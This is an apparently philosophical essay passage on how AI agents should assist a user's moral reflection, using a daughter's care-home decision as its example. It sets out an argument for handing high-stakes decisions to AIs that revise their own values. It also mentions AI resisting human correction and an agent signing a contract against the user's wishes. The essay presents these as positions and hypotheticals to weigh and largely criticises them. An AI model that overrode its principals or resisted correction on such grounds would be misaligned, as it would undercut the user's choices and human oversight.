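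An anti-realist might accept an ideal advisor theory and hold that a person's reflective conclusions make something right or wrong for her. The philosopher David Enoch asks why an anti-realist would appeal to idealised attitudes instead of actual ones. Someone puts new batteries in a watch so that it shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, new batteries couldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, if the daughter's attitudes create the answer, it is unclear why her rested and informed attitudes should count for more than her tired ones.

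Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives a person a more accurate idea of her options. He compares it to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The taster cleanses her palate between flavours and tries them in different orders, because the first one may taste of toothpaste. We can see why this is a better test without believing that there is a correct favourite flavour independent of her.

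The reply works well when the daughter is wrong about what a care home is like. It works less well when the 100 versions of her split 55 to 45, because they all know exactly what each choice involves, so their disagreement doesn't come from missing information. Some anti-realists would conclude that neither choice is better for her. Carlsmith thinks people can't forever try to approximate who they would become under ideal conditions, and have to create themselves, often here and now. On this view, the agent may tell the daughter that there is no hidden answer she has overlooked.

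If a user would reach different conclusions depending on which argument she heard first, there is no single conclusion for the agent to move her away from. The agent could then choose its opening argument to produce a particular result, and a test that looked for the one conclusion she would have reached anyway would not detect this. The objection has to be to the agent's method, because it chose the order for its effect and didn't tell her.

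The realist and the anti-realist can agree that she should hear both orders. They differ more about whether the agent should add its own opinion. A realist has a reason to want that opinion if the agent is good at moral questions, just as a patient has a reason to want a good doctor's opinion. For this anti-realist, the agent's opinion may draw her attention to something, but it can't be evidence of an answer that doesn't exist yet.

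### Redundant or forbidden

The reflection baseline seems to leave an agent no useful way to help with moral reasoning. The daughter doesn't need help to reach a conclusion she would reach anyway, and the agent mustn't lead her to any other.

The natural reply is that she would reach the conclusion anyway only if she had a year of free time, which she will never have. Her father needs somewhere to live this month. An agent could help her reach the same conclusion sooner, with fewer mistakes, and in time to act on it, though each of these benefits has limits.

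The agent can find in a minute what would take the daughter a week of phone calls, such as how often residents of the home near the park fall at night. This saves her time without changing her conclusion. But some thinking is slow because it depends on experience. She may have to spend several bad afternoons with her father before she knows whether she could do it for years. An agent that described those afternoons and asked her to decide tonight would change her reflection rather than just speed it up.

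**Fewer errors.** If she has added up the fees wrongly or misremembers what she promised, the agent can correct her. Loeb's example of the lawyer involves this kind of error. It is harder to say whether her guilt is an error. The agent may steer her toward the care home if it treats guilt as a bias and reasons it away, or toward keeping her father with her if it treats guilt as moral insight. Carlsmith asks how something can be a bias about values if there is no independent truth for it to distort. The agent would have to rely on her own view of guilt, which she may be unsure about.

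Suppose the home near the park will hold its room only until Friday, and the daughter would need months to make up her mind. The agent could predict her conclusion and tell her now. A correct prediction would let her act by Friday on the conclusion she would have taken months to reach. But unless she also understands the reasons, this is moral deference, even though she is deferring to an imagined version of herself. If the prediction is wrong, the agent has pushed her away from her own conclusion while claiming to report it.

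The agent can often do better by giving her more time. It could ask the manager for two more weeks, or arrange respite care so that she doesn't have to decide about the promise yet. This help is worth having even if she eventually reaches the conclusion she would have reached alone.

Help needn't be redundant, even when it leads a person to a conclusion they would have reached anyway. It is harder to say when help that leads them elsewhere is manipulative, because nobody reasons about morality entirely alone. A boy from Mark Twain's slaveholding home town could have thought by himself for years without reaching the arguments against slavery. If it is manipulation to lead someone to a conclusion he wouldn't have reached alone, an abolitionist who changed the boy's mind with honest arguments would count as manipulating him.

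Good conditions for thinking surely include hearing from abolitionists, as defenders of the baseline could reply, but then the boy is no longer reaching his conclusions alone. If he may talk to a wise stranger, he could presumably also talk to a wise AI. His ideal conclusion would then depend partly on what the AI said, so it couldn't serve as an independent check on the AI.

The test is useful only if someone specifies which conversations count as part of good conditions. A reasonable choice would be to include conversations with honest people on every side of the question and leave out those with the agent whose influence is in dispute. This choice is a moral judgement about what good thinking requires, and developers should admit that they are making it.

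### Checking what nobody can observe

The daughter has one life, so nobody can find out what she would have concluded in her free year. An agent could run 100 simulated reflections on its own model of her, but these would inherit the model's mistakes about what she values. A 55 to 45 split among them would be a poor basis for telling her what she really thinks, so the agent should be careful.

Partial checks are more practical. The simplest is to ask her again later, without the agent. Suppose she decides on Sunday night, after a long conversation, that her father must move at once. If she has changed her mind by the following weekend, after some sleep and a talk with a friend, the conversation probably swayed her because she was tired. But if she hasn't changed her mind, that shows little, because the effect of a one-sided argument can also last, as it seemed to in Teng and colleagues' experiment.

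Reversing the order of the arguments tests for path dependence more directly, but the daughter can't forget the first version before she hears the second. Developers could instead give each order to a different large group of users. If, in an invented example, 70% of one group and 40% of the other decided that an old promise still binds, the order would clearly matter, and the developers could have the agent warn people about it. This test would measure the effect of order on users in general, but not on the daughter. It would also miss any argument that the agent left out of both versions.

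A third check is to consult several independent advisors. Suppose each advisor has a 20% chance of giving the daughter bad advice. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong less than 1% of the time, but if they all make the same mistake for the same reason, the chance is still 20%. Three chatbots from different companies may be much closer to the second case, since they learn from similar writing and their developers train them on people's approval. They will also share a mistake if the daughter gives all three the same one-sided account of her brother. It would help to let him describe the quarrel as well, and to consult someone who has met the family.

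Carlsmith discusses another sign of bad influence, that the method would have worked whatever its message. If an orator can convince people of anything, the fact that he convinced you doesn't support his conclusion. Developers could test an agent for this by having it argue for opposite conclusions with different volunteers. If it could talk most people into either keeping or breaking a promise, everyone should be suspicious. But Carlsmith points out that this sign isn't conclusive, because people would also have loved a different home town or family if they had grown up in it. He also worries about influences that work only because of their content, such as a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An outsider couldn't easily tell whether those readers had gained an insight or lost something valuable.

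All these checks are better at detecting bad influence than at confirming good influence. If the daughter changes her mind after a night's sleep, the agent should stop quoting her Sunday decision back to her. Even if she passes every check, she may have reached a conclusion she wouldn't have reached in her free year.

### Who should do the reflecting

Some AI alignment researchers want people to decide when and how AI enters their moral thinking, and would rather not rely at all on conclusions people are only imagined to reach. Meanwhile, AI should give people time and safety to work out what they want, and keep their options open. The worst reason to involve AI would be a company's need to release a product quickly to keep up with its rivals.

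The daughter could tell her agent to handle the fees and not weigh in on the promise, or ask it to present her brother's case on Saturday, after she has slept. Anyone who reads the conversation can check whether the agent obeyed, which is a large advantage over a test that depends on what she would have concluded in a free year she never had.

The weakness is that people often have only a vague idea of how they want AI to affect their values. If the daughter asks for help to be fairer to her brother, she might want to resent him less, see his side more clearly or stop letting him off so lightly. The agent has to choose, and its choice may depend on habits from its training rather than on what she wants. A small misunderstanding can then grow. Suppose the agent takes "fairer" to mean less resentful and helps her let things go. When she then complains less, the agent records that she values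 peace in the family and encourages her to let more go, leading her in a direction she didn't choose when she asked for its help.

Defenders of the view point out that new kinds of work, compulsory schooling and weaker family ties have also changed people's values without anyone asking them first, and think these changes may have done more than AI will. They may be right, but an agent can check what a person means by fairness, which was not possible with the industrial revolution. For example, the agent can ask the daughter which of the three things she wants, and ask again a month later.

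Leaving people in charge also means that they can ignore good advice. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) considers this a reason to take most high-stakes decisions out of human hands. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written while the blogger was a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues that AIs could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and could keep up with events that move too fast for human decisions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks these AIs should reason about morality for themselves and change their values when they find good arguments. The essay is about the long-term future of civilisation, not one family's care arrangements, but it challenges the idea that AI should help people reflect and then leave the decision to them.

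On this view, consulting a wise AI isn't enough. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and they would probably treat an AI's unwelcome moral advice the same way. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over such an AI to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. People would hand over decisions only after the AIs had shown that they were aligned, coherent, good at philosophy and willing to keep revising their values. The AIs would also have to do well at less important decisions first, such as how to run a company.

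The chess comparison assumes what is in dispute. Carlsen's opponents can see that he wins, but people who disagree about morality also disagree about what would count as success. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that moral answers are harder to verify than answers in many other fields, and suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers can recognise a good argument, but they have for centuries made good arguments for conclusions that other philosophers reject, so their high opinion of the AIs wouldn't show that the AIs had reached the right conclusions.

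The handover also relies on the reflection baseline if there are no moral facts for the AIs to follow. In that case, Bentham's Bulldog wants them to act like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. Somebody would still have to predict those conclusions, and the seats could change with the order in which people heard the arguments. But a parliament handles a split better than majority rule does, because the 45% keep some influence over the result.

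According to the essay, people also have a reason to do now what they would want to do if they reflected and knew more. Someone about to drink from a poisoned glass has a reason to stop, because she would put it down if she knew about the poison. This case is easy because a single fact would change her mind, and she would accept it as soon as she heard it. If an AI told the daughter to break her promise because her ideal self would, it might have no such fact to give her.

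*Free agents* describes how an AI might develop its own moral views. Its designer gives it a starting set of values, which determine how desirable it finds different states of the world. It learns to reason because reasoning helps it get what it values. It can then use the same skill to question and replace those values, much as someone might stop valuing prayer after losing their faith. The post argues that an AI that perfectly obeyed the rule "Do not harm any human" would still be relying on its designer's understanding of good and bad.

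The post sketches such an agent but doesn't present a working system. It suggests a modest experiment in which a language model scores some sentences morally, is prompted to reason about what matters, and then scores them again. It adds that changed scores wouldn't be enough to show independent thinking, because something else might explain them. The daughter's agent might also abandon its starting values for worse ones, and the design doesn't guarantee that it would notice.

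*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* is more cautious. It considers training AI to pursue what is good rather than what people want, but calls this scary because it might not fail gracefully. It prefers using AI to make many people wiser and better at cooperating, so that they learn to reflect well before they hand over any decisions. It also suggests giving AI systems some moral education as a backup, in case they end up in control by accident. A possible drawback is that an AI's own moral motives might sometimes lead it to resist human correction.

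That drawback matters more when a personal agent acts than when it advises. The daughter could benefit from an advisor that had thought hard about promises and disagreed with her, as long as it told her that the view was its own. But if it decided that her promise was void and signed the contract while she was at work, it would no longer be representing her. *Free agents* notes that an agent can think independently without acting independently, and that a free agent could be as restricted as a chatbot that only answers yes or no. Her agent could argue with her about the promise and still need her permission before it accepted the room.
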